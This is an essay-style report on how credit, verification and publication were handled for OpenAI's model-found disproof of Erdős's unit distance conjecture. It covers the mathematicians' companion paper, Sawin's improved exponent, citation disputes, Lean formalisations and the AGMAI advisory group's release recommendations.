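Nine mathematicians signed the companion paper, but not all of them independently checked the model's text line by line. Litt describes checking as his task, and Sawin told Gizmodo that he tried to understand each step and see how he would do it more efficiently. Sawin changed almost every step, but only because he wanted a good explicit exponent. "There was definitely nothing wrong with the original argument," he said. Timothy Gowers did not assess the details.

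Litt was convinced quickly, partly because the raw output cites standard theorems instead of proving them. A specialist who already trusts those theorems mainly has to confirm that they apply and that the final inequality holds.

Victor Wang also thought that brevity made the checking easier, but he meant the "final digested argument" in the companion paper. The mathematicians had simplified the proof, so their improvements also made it easier to check.

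The custom of merely thanking people who check a proof would be harder to justify if the proof were much longer. A panel of twelve referees spent about four years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture and could not certify all of it. Bill Gasarch predicts on Computational Complexity that "we will all be grad students, verifying and cleaning up what AI outputs". Graduate students who do that much work on a paper can often expect to be co-authors. If checking AI proofs becomes a large part of a mathematician's job, a line of thanks will not be enough credit.

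OpenAI's paper doesn't acknowledge the outside mathematicians by name. Litt did the kind of work that an acknowledgement is for, but readers learn of it only from the companion paper. Sawin's paper, by comparison, names and thanks his eight coauthors on the companion paper, as well as Sellke, Sawhney and Sébastien Bubeck.

### How independent the comments were

OpenAI chose the mathematicians, asked for their comments and released the companion paper with its own announcement. According to Scientific American, the company was not directly involved in writing the comments. The paper's acknowledgements list research councils, universities and foundations as funders, but not OpenAI.

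Some of the comments are unflattering, and a publicity department would be unlikely to write them. Melanie Matchett Wood criticised the model's citations, and Wang asked whether mathematicians who post their work freely online mean to make it freely available to AI companies too.

In its announcement, OpenAI quoted Bloom's "moderated yes" and his hopeful closing paragraph but left out a paragraph between them, where he suspects that some people in the field will be "a little disappointed with how little this tells us". OpenAI did link to the full paper and described the outsiders' work as giving a "substantially richer picture" than the original solution.

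How OpenAI recruited the nine mathematicians matters little for judging whether the proof is correct, because any number theorist can now read it and look for a mistake. It matters more for judging the proof's importance. A journal editor chooses referees, keeps their names from the author and can ask someone known to be sceptical. Here the company with the most to gain chose the commentators, and nobody outside it knows whether anyone declined. Gowers's and Tsimerman's praise is good evidence of what two eminent mathematicians think, but not of what a wider sample would have said.

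### The versions compared

All three proofs follow the same plan. They use number fields of growing degree to get many "unit steps", which are numbers with absolute value 1 in every coordinate. The table shows where the proofs differ.

| | Model's raw output | Companion paper | Sawin's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base of the tower | A cubic field built from ℓ primes | The rational numbers | A quadratic field built from 13 primes |
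| Degrees of the real fields | Powers of 3 | Powers of 2 | Powers of 2 |
| Primes that supply the unit steps | About ℓ²/100 or more, all completely split | One completely split prime, 101 | 22 primes from 2 to 179, not completely split |
| Power of each prime | 1 | About 7.6 × 10^17 | Between 6 and 50 |
| Exponent | 1 + δ, with no value for δ | About 1 + 6.24 × 10^(−38) | 1.014114 |

In a footnote, Sawin credits Wang with suggesting the change from powers of 3 to powers of 2. Alon and colleagues found the model's choice of 3 puzzling and could point only to a line in its chain of thought about "nuisances" that disappear for such towers. But the raw output includes a reason, which is that using 3 avoids difficulties at the infinite primes. The construction needs fields that contain only real numbers. If a real field became complex further up the tower, the tower's symmetry group would contain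 an element of order 2, which is impossible in a group whose order is a power of 3. With powers of 2, this condition has to be imposed separately, but Alon and colleagues found the notation a little simpler.

Sawin suggested using a single split prime, which changes the count of ideals in the proof. For a real field of degree f, the t primes in the model's proof give 2^(tf) choices of ideal, whereas a single prime to the power k gives (k + 1)^f. Either number can outgrow the class number, but raising k is easier than adding primes, because each new prime adds relations to the tower's symmetry group. In the companion paper's example, the group has five generators and at most six relations, just within the limit of 5²/4 = 6.25 for keeping the tower infinite.

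The companion paper's exponent exceeds 1 by so little because the nine mathematicians chose almost the smallest k that works. Their argument needs k + 1 to exceed 18r³/π, where r = 510,510 is the product of the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and they rounded up to the next whole number. With this k, the formula takes the logarithm of a ratio that exceeds 1 by less than one part in 10^18 and divides it by about 1.4 × 10^19, which leaves roughly 10^(−38). Doubling k would raise the exponent's excess over 1 to about 2.5 × 10^(−20). The published number therefore reflects a preference for a simple example and is almost no guide to the strength of the method.

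Sawin wanted a respectable exponent, so he looked for inefficiencies throughout the argument. The model used only primes that split completely, the smallest of which are typically enormous. Sawin found a way to use small primes that split only partly. He also replaced the class number with the smaller relative class number, for which Stéphane Louboutin had proved a sharper bound. Finally, he counted unit distances per point instead of in total. With these changes, his formula gives about 3.882/275.06, or 0.0141.

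He also proved that no choice of fields and primes lets his two main counting lemmas give an exponent above about 1.243. The upper bound is 4/3, so raising the lower bound to match it would need at least one new idea.

### How the papers divide the credit

Alon and colleagues credit the theorem to OpenAI's model and describe their own proof as "human-digested, somewhat simplified, and somewhat generalized". They thank Peter Sarnak and Kannan Soundararajan for discussions. They name Sawin as the source of the single prime but don't credit Wang for the change to powers of 2, which was his idea.

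Bloom credited people with significant improvements to the proof and wrote that they still play a vital role in digesting it and exploring its consequences. Comparing the versions supports his view that the proof became simpler. The nine mathematicians improved the proof, but the main theorem of their companion paper is the same as OpenAI's, that some fixed exponent above 1 is possible. Sawin's own paper made an important improvement to the result itself.

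Sawin divides the credit differently in that paper. He attributes the disproof to "a team at OpenAI" and describes the roles of Lijie Chen, Sellke and Sawhney in nearly the same words that Gasarch used a few days later. Gasarch linked to the paper and may well have taken the wording from it. Sawin is therefore also a source for Chen's role, and he had been in touch with the people involved.

Sawin thus signed two papers in the same week, the companion paper, which credits the theorem to a model, and his own, which credits it to people who used one. He told Gizmodo that AI is currently a tool for mathematicians, which fits the wording of his own paper better. The nine may have preferred another description when they wrote together, but none of them has explained the difference. A careful mathematician's use of both descriptions suggests that mathematicians do not yet have a settled way to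 credit such a result.

Sawin told OpenAI that he was writing his own paper, and the company had no objection. In *Authorship in the AI Age*, Lance Fortnow puzzled over a merged paper, which would have only Sawin and OpenAI to list as authors. Readers of such a paper might think that Sawin had helped to disprove the conjecture, or that the model had found the exponent 1.014. His separate paper avoids both mistakes. It also explains, lemma by lemma, what he changed and which of his ideas the companion paper had also used, which is more than an author list could show.

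The mathematicians asked to check the proof also got early access to it, a benefit that no acknowledgement records. Sawin could start on improvements about eleven days before the public saw the argument, and OpenAI mentioned his forthcoming result in its announcement. A forum user called mlewko beat his exponent on 21 May, the day after the announcement, with 1.03184, which *Erdős unit distance exponent* lists as unverified. mlewko's improvement reuses Sawin's argument with better numerical choices that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced, so it also adds to Sawin's credit.

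### The CRediT roles as a worked example

CRediT, the standard list of fourteen contributor roles, could in principle distinguish these contributions in more detail than an author line does. The table applies eight of the roles to the people and the model. It covers three papers, although a journal would ask for a separate statement for each.

| CRediT role | The model | OpenAI's staff | The nine | Sawin, in his own paper |
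|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Unclear: pursued a disproof of a problem it had been given | Chose the collection of problems | Unclear: OpenAI solicited the comments | Chose to seek an explicit exponent |
| Methodology | Devised the construction | No known part | Single prime and powers of 2 | Changed almost every step |
| Formal analysis | Produced the proof | Supplied details with AI help | Proved the simplified version | Proved the explicit bound |
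| Software | None | Unclear: built a general-purpose model | None known | A short check of his primes |
| Resources | None | Supplied the computing | None known | None known |
| Validation | None known | Made the first human check | Litt and others checked the proof | Unclear: reworked the steps for another purpose |
| Writing, original draft | Raw output | Unclear: rewrote it with AI help | Companion paper | Whole paper |
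| Writing, review and editing | Unclear: Codex, a separate agent, helped | Edited OpenAI's paper | Not divided by person | Revised his own text |

CRediT's clearest gap is that it has no role for proving a theorem. Its designers had laboratory and data-based research largely in mind, and they define formal analysis as applying mathematical or other formal techniques to study data, which a proof doesn't have in that sense. The model's discovery and Sawin's simplification of it both have to go under methodology and formal analysis. The scheme allows a contributor's part to be marked "lead", "equal" or "supporting", which would help, but someone still has to decide how much a simplification counts compared with the original idea.

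Conceptualization is unclear for a different reason. The staff who chose the problems did it if the term means setting the aim, but the model did part of it if the term includes the decision to try to disprove Erdős's conjecture, which the prompt did not suggest.

CRediT has no rule about how closely software must relate to the paper, so its software role again leaves open whether building a general tool contributes to every result obtained with it.

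The list of roles would be more useful for the companion paper, because it could show some of the difference between Litt's check, Wang's suggestion, Sawin's idea and Gowers's essay on difficulty. But the list does not distinguish mathematics from commentary, so Gowers would still have the same writing role as someone who drafted the proof.

CRediT also describes contributions without specifying which of them are enough for authorship. Each journal decides that, so a journal could accept every entry in the table and still disagree with OpenAI about the byline.

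### How later papers cite the result

Later authors generally credit the disproof to OpenAI or its model, though in different words. One week after the announcement, Senger wrote in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026) that the conjecture "was recently disproved by artificial intelligence". He gave two references, which readers have to look up to learn whose system it was. He credited Sawin separately for the explicit exponent.

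*Algorithmic exploration of the unit distance problem in the rational plane* (Rodis, 2026) is more specific about credit. Rodis refers to results "developed by an OpenAI model" and improved by Sawin, and his bibliography lists OpenAI as the author of the original paper. He cites the companion paper only as an example of current work on the problem, and does not mention in his introduction that the nine mathematicians checked or simplified the proof.

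Emmerich does give the nine mathematicians a distinct role in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026). He names them and writes that they provided a "human-verified exposition" after OpenAI announced the counterexample, and that Sawin then refined the bound. The companion paper divides the credit similarly.

Emmerich's work depends on Sawin's paper, not on OpenAI's. Sawin had written his exponent as an explicit formula in terms of a few sets of primes and whole numbers, and Emmerich, who is not a specialist in algebraic number theory, treated choosing them as an optimisation problem. His program first reproduced Sawin's value and then raised it to 0.01526 with the same thirteen primes for the base field, in under ten minutes on an ordinary computer. With 67 primes, he and a collaborator report more than 0.031. The model's proof would have been a much harder starting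 point because it has no explicit exponent. An explanation or a reworked proof can therefore earn its own citations by giving other people something they can use.

The online table of record bounds credits even smaller steps. One row records that a MathOverflow user called spiderduckpig raised the exponent from 1.03184 to 1.03188 by replacing two primes in mlewko's list, an improvement too small for any journal to publish as a paper. The table credits the disproof itself to OpenAI's model and the "human-verified writeup" to the nine mathematicians.

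*The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), by Bloom, Sawin, Carl Schildkraut and Dmitrii Zhelezov, cites the companion paper in refuting another well-known conjecture, that a finite set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products. *More sum-product type counterexamples* (2026) also cites the companion paper, along with a post in which Bloom connects the unit distance and sum-product problems through number fields. The new theorem may turn out to be Bloom and Sawin's largest reward for studying the model's proof, since they can sign it without any dispute over who found the earlier proof.

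Citations can also shift credit by accident. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a paper about a system of many AI agents for mathematical research, credits OpenAI's model with the counterexample and the mathematicians with distilling, simplifying and verifying it. But it cites the same reference for both their version and "the OpenAI solution". If other papers also use one reference for both, and that reference is the companion paper, anyone counting citations will credit the nine mathematicians with a theorem that they expressly attribute to the model.

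The same paper reports that its system, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, found the central structure of OpenAI's solution after fifteen rounds of exploration and produced a 22-page draft. This run came after OpenAI's announcement, when the people who set it up already knew that the conjecture was false. Mathematicians often share credit when they independently prove a theorem at about the same time, but because of that prior knowledge, the run is better evidence of what such systems can do than grounds for sharing credit for the discovery.

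## Credit for the earlier mathematics behind the proof

Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the disproof did a poor job of crediting the earlier work it used.

Citations in a mathematics paper record where the author got an idea and distinguish the author's results from earlier ones. They also let readers check borrowed steps. Without a reference for Shafarevich's estimate, for example, a reader of the raw output who wants to confirm that it applies to the field in question has to know where to find it.

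Mathematicians often rediscover one another's results, because the literature is huge and different fields can describe the same idea in different words. An author who has never come across an earlier paper cannot have taken anything from it, so colleagues forgive the missing citation. They still expect the author to add the citation after learning of the paper, because readers need to know what is new.

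### Wood's argument

In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Wood complains that the literature contains a history of closely related ideas, which "Chat GPT's paper" does not reference appropriately. If a human had written it, she argues, mathematicians would assume that the author did not know the earlier work and had found the ideas independently, because professional norms require mathematicians to cite whatever influenced them. Wood thinks this reasoning fails for a model, which is "in some sense 'familiar' with all the previous work".

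She told Scientific American more bluntly that a human who knew those results and did not credit them would have committed "professional malpractice", but she did not accuse OpenAI of malpractice.

Wood is also worried about papers that people will write using ideas an AI has suggested. These writers may never have heard of the earlier work, but their ideas might still not be independent of it, because the model trained on that work. Wood wants mathematicians to agree on how to cite in these cases.

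Her argument assumes that a model retains the content of the papers it was trained on and that this content influenced the proof. Both assumptions are easier to test by examining the particular ideas the proof used.

### Where the ideas came from

Alon and colleagues write that the argument "relies crucially on ideas" that they trace, at least in retrospect, to three groups of mathematicians. Golod and Shafarevich supplied the infinite towers of number fields. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna supplied a way to control which primes split in these towers, and Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh supplied a way to turn split primes into useful numbers.

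Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's method is called tower cutting. Each suitable prime determines elements of the tower's symmetry group, called Frobenius elements, and the prime splits completely exactly when these are trivial. Adding relations that make them trivial therefore forces the prime to split completely, but too many relations would make the tower finite. To avoid this, the method uses primes whose Frobenius elements lie in the Frattini subgroup, which consists of the elements that can be left out of any generating set. The group then needs the same number of generators as before, so the limit on relations doesn't change.

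Hajir and Maire published a version of this method in 2001, and their paper with Ramakrishna followed in 2021. The later paper's result is stronger than what the model used. Relations deeper in the group do less to make it finite, so the three mathematicians can keep choosing new primes at greater depths and still obtain an infinite tower, in which infinitely many primes split completely. The model cut its tower only at a fixed depth and got finitely many such primes.

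Ellenberg and Venkatesh contributed the pigeonhole step. In a 2007 paper, they wanted to bound the number of ideal classes whose ℓ-th power is trivial. They took the ℓ-th powers of various small split primes, showed that two of these must fall in the same class, and used their ratio to produce a number of controlled size. The model also looked for ideals in the same class, but the unit distance proof needs exponentially many numbers instead of one. Their common denominator can be any size as long as it stays fixed along the tower, whereas the exact size of the denominator mattered in Ellenberg and Venkatesh's argument.

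Alon and colleagues say that Ellenberg and Venkatesh recorded this idea in their 2007 paper, but credit it to Philippe Michel and Kannan Soundararajan as well.

Other precedents are more distant. Hendrik Lenstra used infinite class field towers to construct error-correcting codes in 1986, and Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman used lattices from such towers to pack spheres in 1987. A high-dimensional lattice is an obvious tool for those two problems, which are naturally high-dimensional, but a much less obvious one for a problem about points in the plane.

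Some of the background is hard to credit to a particular paper. Arul Shankar notes that number theorists in arithmetic statistics, which counts objects such as number fields, are used to fixing a prime and varying the field. Mathematicians pick up this habit of thought from colleagues.

Alon and colleagues count the use of fields of growing degree as new, along with two lemmas that they call "the key novelty". The first lemma turns a lattice with many unit steps into a set of points in the plane, and the second produces the unit steps. The second follows Ellenberg and Venkatesh's idea, so its novelty is mainly in how many unit steps it produces. The paper illustrates this with the number of ways to write 4D² as a sum of two squares. In a fixed field of real numbers, that number grows more slowly than any power of D, but along the tower of fields of growing degree, it can grow exponentially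 with the degree while D stays the same.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The magazine judged that the tools were old but that applying them to this problem appeared to be new.

### The references in OpenAI's paper

The table compares the sources that Alon and colleagues give with the credit in OpenAI's two texts.

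| Ingredient | Source in the companion paper | Raw output | OpenAI paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | Erdős | No mention | Cites Erdős |
| Infinite towers | Golod and Shafarevich | Names only | Cites their work and a textbook |
| Forcing primes to split | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna | "Standard", with no names | Credits the 2001 and 2021 papers |
| Pigeonhole on ideal classes | Ellenberg and Venkatesh | No source | No source |
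| Codes and sphere packings from towers | Lenstra; Litsyn and Tsfasman | No mention | No mention |
| Counting numbers of absolute value 1 in a fixed field | Batyrev and Tschinkel; Akhtari, Vaaler and Widmer | No mention | No mention |

The raw output opens with a reference to "a standard form of the Golod-Shafarevich argument with prescribed splitting". The word "standard" at least indicates that the method is not new, but it doesn't identify who developed it.

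The edited paper credits the earlier mathematics much better. In Remark 3.1, OpenAI describes the field construction as a specialisation of Hajir and Maire's method. It says the step that forces primes to split is "the same tower-cutting mechanism" that the two mathematicians developed further with Ramakrishna. The introduction also names Hajir and Maire.

The paper's reference list has thirty entries. Fifteen concern distances between points or related combinatorics, and eight are textbooks and monographs on number theory or group theory. Five are original works by Golod and Shafarevich, Shafarevich, and Chebotarev, including two English translations. The last two are the papers on tower cutting. In *Authorship in the AI Age*, Lance Fortnow calls this a "healthy references section", which is a fair description of how it covers the history of the problem and the standard theorems.

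Wood's complaint still applies to the pigeonhole step. OpenAI calls it "a class-group pigeonhole" and proves it in full, but doesn't mention Ellenberg and Venkatesh. A referee would probably ask for that reference, though some authors might think the step too elementary to need one. The omission of Lenstra and of Litsyn and Tsfasman is less serious because the proof doesn't depend on their results, but mentioning them would have shown readers that class field towers had already been useful outside pure number theory.

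Wood may have been criticising an earlier draft. The published text mentions that the outside mathematicians had already simplified the argument, so OpenAI was still editing after they had read it. Wood does not list the missing papers individually. If Remark 3.1 was added late, OpenAI had dealt with a large part of her complaint before publication.

### Whether the model knew the earlier work

OpenAI has not published the model's training data, so outsiders cannot confirm that it included any of these papers. It probably included some, since the 2021 paper is free on arXiv. Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters to make it better at predicting text, and the model may learn to use a technique without being able to name its source. People do the same when they learn a technique at a seminar and forget who gave the talk. In either case, it would be wrong to call the later use an independent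 discovery.

The proof contains some evidence about what the model knew. The proof needed enough split primes to outweigh the class number. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's theorem makes this easy, because it allows any number of split primes without a larger base field. The model instead enlarged the base field to allow more split primes, an argument that Alon and colleagues call "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect.

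A specialist with the 2021 theorem in mind would probably have taken the easier route. This suggests that the model had learned the general method but did not recall that paper's main result. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the model may have chosen an argument that it could build from a few standard facts.

Tracing the influence of a particular paper is even harder. Victor Wang thinks the chain of thought "likely indicates" that the model used Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's work, but OpenAI has released only an abridged version. Even the full version might not show whether it did, because Gowers suspects that a lot of "actual thought" could be going on behind each step the model writes down.

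OpenAI could search its training data for passages that resemble the proof. A close match would show only that the model could have learned the idea there. Finding no match would not prove that the model developed the idea independently, because a model can learn a technique from many sources that describe it differently. A more direct test would be to train the same model without the relevant papers and see whether it still found the proof. That would be very expensive, and OpenAI would also have to remove later papers and lecture notes that explain the same methods.

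The case for citing the earlier work doesn't depend on such tests, because readers need the references either way. OpenAI's staff published the paper and could have searched the literature first, whatever the model remembered. They also had number theorists reading drafts. What the model knew does matter for deciding whether the omission was a kind of plagiarism.

### Wang's question

Fortnow says he would not list as authors the mathematicians whose work went into the training data, even if it were possible. Mathematicians cite the people whose work they rely on instead of adding them as authors. This seems right for Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, who had no part in the disproof and could not be expected to take responsibility for it. But citation does not credit the many others whose papers helped the model learn number theory without contributing an identifiable step. Human authors do not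 cite everyone who taught them either, though they do not usually sell what they have learned on the scale that an AI company does.

Wang raises this commercial side in the companion paper, writing that the "implicit social contract" between mathematicians and AI companies deserves more attention. He asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had in mind, when they wrote their "beautiful papers", that an AI might use them to obtain headline results with large financial consequences. He also asks about work posted freely online, which extends the issue to everyone who uses arXiv. He answers neither question, and none of the three mathematicians appears to have responded publicly.

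Mathematicians let anyone use their published theorems for free and expect credit in return, which helps them get jobs and grants. OpenAI met that expectation by crediting Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna in Remark 3.1. They would have no obvious claim to a share of the profits, since copyright protects the wording of a paper and not the theorem in it, and companies have long used published mathematics without paying its authors. But the company now also trains its models on the papers themselves, and the resulting model can compete with the people who wrote them.

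Mathematicians may share less if they decide this is a bad deal. In September, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted Terence Tao's warning that mathematicians may now have an incentive to keep promising research directions private. Tao thinks this would reverse centuries of open science and seriously damage the field in the long term.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations that month shows why someone might keep quiet. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company said it started the work after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been resolved. A rumour contains no proof to cite, but it is still a useful hint about where to look. Willison also quotes someone involved in the dispute who asked OpenAI about training and got no answer.

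### The misconduct charge over the August results

The ten results that OpenAI announced in August led to a more serious accusation. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University argued in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the company had effectively plagiarised his research. He called the pattern "completely systematic" and said it "points to research misconduct". The headline refers to "experts", but Miller is the only one in the article who makes that charge.

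His complaint concerns sphere packing, the problem of how densely equal balls can fill a space, here one with at least a thousand dimensions. OpenAI's model improved the best upper bound. The magazine reported that the proof depends on an argument that first appeared in a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator, and that OpenAI presented the argument as its own in its paper.

A statement on Yeshiva University's website, *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, says the 2016 paper was easy to find. It was the first result in a Google search for the names Cohn and Elkies with "Mellin Transform", until OpenAI's own paper overtook it an hour later. The statement suggests that OpenAI may have been careless, or that a model may have absorbed the literature so thoroughly that the company can no longer find the right citations. The second explanation is close to Wood's worry, but the search is evidence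 against it, at least in this case, because someone who understood the proof well enough to pick those search terms could have found the source without knowing anything about the model's training.

flyingpenguin's *ThanksNOTgiving*, a blog post highly critical of OpenAI, complicates the charge. It reports that the August paper does cite the 2016 paper, by Henry Cohn and Miller, but only once and for a preliminary step. If so, the people preparing the manuscript knew of the paper and could not plead ignorance, yet readers would still get the impression that the main argument was new. OpenAI promised to update its paper after the complaints, however, so the citation may not have been in the version that Miller first read.

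Whether this amounts to misconduct depends partly on intent. US federal rules for federally funded research count plagiarism as misconduct only if someone commits it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Miller thinks OpenAI acted deliberately. The evidence he gives in the article shows that the argument was already in print, which supports a demand for proper credit but is not enough to establish intent.

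The other disputed result is about groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can reproduce any finite part of its multiplication table almost perfectly. Mathematicians had wondered for more than twenty years whether every group is sofic. According to MathWorld's *Soficity Conjecture*, OpenAI's proof shows that a group built from the binary Leavitt algebra is not sofic.

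According to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, the argument builds on earlier work by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom. Kun had proved that when finite graphs approximate a group with a rigidity condition called property (T), they break up, after negligible changes, into highly connected pieces known as expanders. Kun and Thom then showed that a good enough approximation on a single expander strongly restricts any group that commutes with the original one. OpenAI's model found a way to match the separate pieces and extract one expander to which Kun and Thom's theorem applies. It then chose a commuting group that violates the restrictions, which gives a contradiction.

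HUN-REN reports that OpenAI's manuscript identifies both theorems as the principal inputs to this part of the proof. That fits Francesco Fournier-Facio's view that the announcement was more at fault than the paper. The announcement originally claimed that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade" (Willison, 2026). In a narrow sense this may have been true of sofic groups, since nobody had found a group that was not sofic. But Fournier-Facio argues that Kun's 2016 paper and Kun and Thom's 2019 paper show that mathematicians had not reached a stalemate.

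The earlier authors have kept working on the problem. Kun and Thom have since published a stronger form of part of the argument, and Fournier-Facio has constructed another group that is not sofic. Thom, whose theorem the proof depends on heavily, called OpenAI's result "creative and at the same time elementary".

After the criticism, OpenAI revised the announcement to say that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem", without claiming that progress had stopped. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper that week. Authors routinely add references after colleagues complain, but Miller wanted credit for the central argument. An extra bibliography entry would give him that only if the text also said what the 2016 paper had contributed.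 There appears to be no public finding of misconduct against OpenAI.

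## Publishing AI proofs outside journals

OpenAI could revise its August paper without asking an editor or issuing a correction notice, because it had released the paper itself. It has the same control over the unit distance paper, which is a PDF on the company's website.

At a journal, referees would have checked the paper and an editor would have decided whether it deserved readers' attention. The journal would then have published a fixed version for others to cite, issued a correction if someone found a mistake, and kept the paper available. Journals also help mathematicians get jobs, because hiring committees treat a paper in a good journal as evidence of quality. Goldman (2026), a research director at the French research organisation CNRS, argues in *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?* that this is now journals' main function and a poor reason to keep them.

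| Service | How the unit distance proof obtained it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | OpenAI's staff and outside mathematicians read the proof | Referees whom OpenAI did not choose |
| Selection | Specialists praised the result and the press covered it | A decision by an independent editor |
| Fixed, citable version | arXiv hosts the companion paper | An equivalent for OpenAI's own paper |
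| Correction | Wood criticised the citations in the companion paper | A public record of changes to OpenAI's paper |
| Archiving | arXiv preserves the companion paper's complete proof | An independent archive for the raw output |
| Evidence for hiring | The nine outside mathematicians signed a paper | Any named author at OpenAI |

Goldman thinks publication stopped guaranteeing that a proof is correct long ago, since many referees skim the introduction and write a hasty report. He adds that specialists often know whether a paper matters well before a journal accepts it. That was true here, as the outside mathematicians checked the proof in about eleven days. Goldman cites median times from submission to acceptance of 12.2 months at *Advances in Mathematics* and 16.4 months at *Algebra & Number Theory*. At 12.2 months, a journal that received the paper on 20 May 2026 would accept it in late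 May 2027, a year after Sawin improved its theorem.

But few papers get nine expert readers in under two weeks, as this proof did. OpenAI recruited the readers, and the problem was famous. An unknown mathematician with a correct proof of a minor theorem may have no way to get a close reading except by submitting to a journal.

The unit distance paper most obviously lacks a fixed version. For example, it is still unclear whether OpenAI added the remark crediting Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna after Wood complained about citations. A dated record of revisions would settle this. *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, Kim Morrison's entry for the theorem in a collection of Lean problems, cites the paper by the URL of a file on OpenAI's server. If the company replaced that file, the citation would lead to a different text. The theorem would stay on record without the file because arXiv has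 the companion paper, but access to the model's own three pages depends on OpenAI's website and on whatever copies other people have kept.

### What a Lean check establishes

A computer can do part of a referee's job. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its built-in axioms and any further assumptions the file declares, which gives a level of certainty that referees can't offer. When the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, it reported 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

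People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Morrison's version of the unit distance theorem specifies ordinary Euclidean distance. This matters because Lean's main library, Mathlib, by default takes the distance between pairs of real numbers to be the larger of the horizontal and vertical differences.

Someone who used that default by mistake could put half of the n points on a vertical segment of length 1 and the other half on a parallel segment one unit to the right. Every point on the left would then be at distance 1 from every point on the right, which gives n²/4 unit distances. Lean would accept this easy proof, but it would not address Erdős's conjecture.

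Declared assumptions need the same care. If someone copies an earlier theorem into Lean as an assumption and accidentally makes it slightly too strong, the assumption may be false, and Lean will accept a proof of any statement from a false assumption.

A Lean check also leaves people to handle the citations, explain the proof and judge its importance. Trombetti (2026), a professor in Naples, argues in *ProofForum* that mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, which hypothesis the proof mainly depends on, and how to explain the argument to a student. A formal proof may not help them with any of this.

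### The formalisations of the unit distance proof

OpenAI's proof has two Lean formalisations, one of 14,831 lines and the other of roughly 33,000. Both assume the same two earlier theorems. Lean has therefore confirmed that if those two theorems are true, the conjecture is false.

Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) defend this kind of assumption in *Beyond the Library*. They built Theo, a system of AI agents that translates research papers into Lean, and used it on five papers from a leading computer science conference and two OpenAI manuscripts. The subjects of the seven papers include number theory and discrete geometry, so one of the OpenAI manuscripts is probably the unit distance paper.

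Theo first writes any definitions that Mathlib lacks and tests each one by trying to prove well-known facts about it. If the agents cannot prove those facts, the definition may be wrong. Other agents translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language without seeing the original, then compare the two. The system then breaks the proof into lemmas and proves them. Human experts checked the finished formalisations. Two of the conference papers needed no extra axioms, but the others, including both of OpenAI's, relied on well-known theorems from earlier work.

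Soltani Moakhar and colleagues compare assuming cited theorems to peer review, because referees examine the proof in front of them and generally do not recheck every theorem it cites. I think that is a fair defence for a new paper whose sources specialists already trust. Someone else can also remove an assumption later by proving that theorem in Lean and connecting the two files.

No one appears to have publicly announced doing this for the unit distance proof. Morrison's entry was still labelled "Not yet solved" on 12 June 2026, but that evidence is old given how quickly the tools have improved. In September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Like the unit distance proof, that proof uses a lot of algebraic number theory, so someone with similar resources could probably now prove the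 two missing theorems.

Formalising the unit distance proof would bring little practical gain, because number theorists can read the whole argument. Formalisation matters more for proofs that few people can check. Harald Helfgott announced a proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture in 2013, and it eventually ran to more than 500 pages. According to Quanta Magazine, that proof had been formally verified as of 10 November 2026.

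### The Advisory Group's recommendations

By September 2026 OpenAI had many more results to publish. It said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the advisory group, known as AGMAI, whose nine members include Gowers and Wood.

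OpenAI had first approached some of the members about an external advisory board, but they chose to form an independent group instead, with OpenAI's agreement. Hairer (2026), another member, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the nine are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from obvious confidentiality requirements. The group can only advise, and each company remains responsible for what it does.

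The group asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies, and published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September. It first asks AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on private models. Its advice for companies that test them anyway depends on whether a person understands the proof.

If a mathematician fully understands a paper and is responsible for it, AGMAI recommends the traditional route of posting a preprint, submitting the paper to a journal and giving talks about it. If nobody yet understands the paper, AGMAI says the company should release it in a way that helps people understand it.

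AGMAI wants companies to search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently. This would resolve most of Wood's complaint about the unit distance proof. The group also wants companies to have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. It accepts that current models may fall short of human standards, but expects companies to do their best before mathematicians take over.

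The results should go into scholarly repositories that no AI company controls. A repository should give each paper a lasting identifier and record later changes. The group would also like repositories to let readers comment.

### The October repository

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice. The table compares AGMAI's main recommendations with what OpenAI did.

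| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Continued, and defended the practice |
| Cite earlier sources of the ideas | Promised further improvement in future releases |
| Write proofs as conventional papers | Promised further improvement in future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site, while exploring alternatives |
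| Record changes and provide lasting identifiers | Keeps earlier versions public and gives each paper a citation block |
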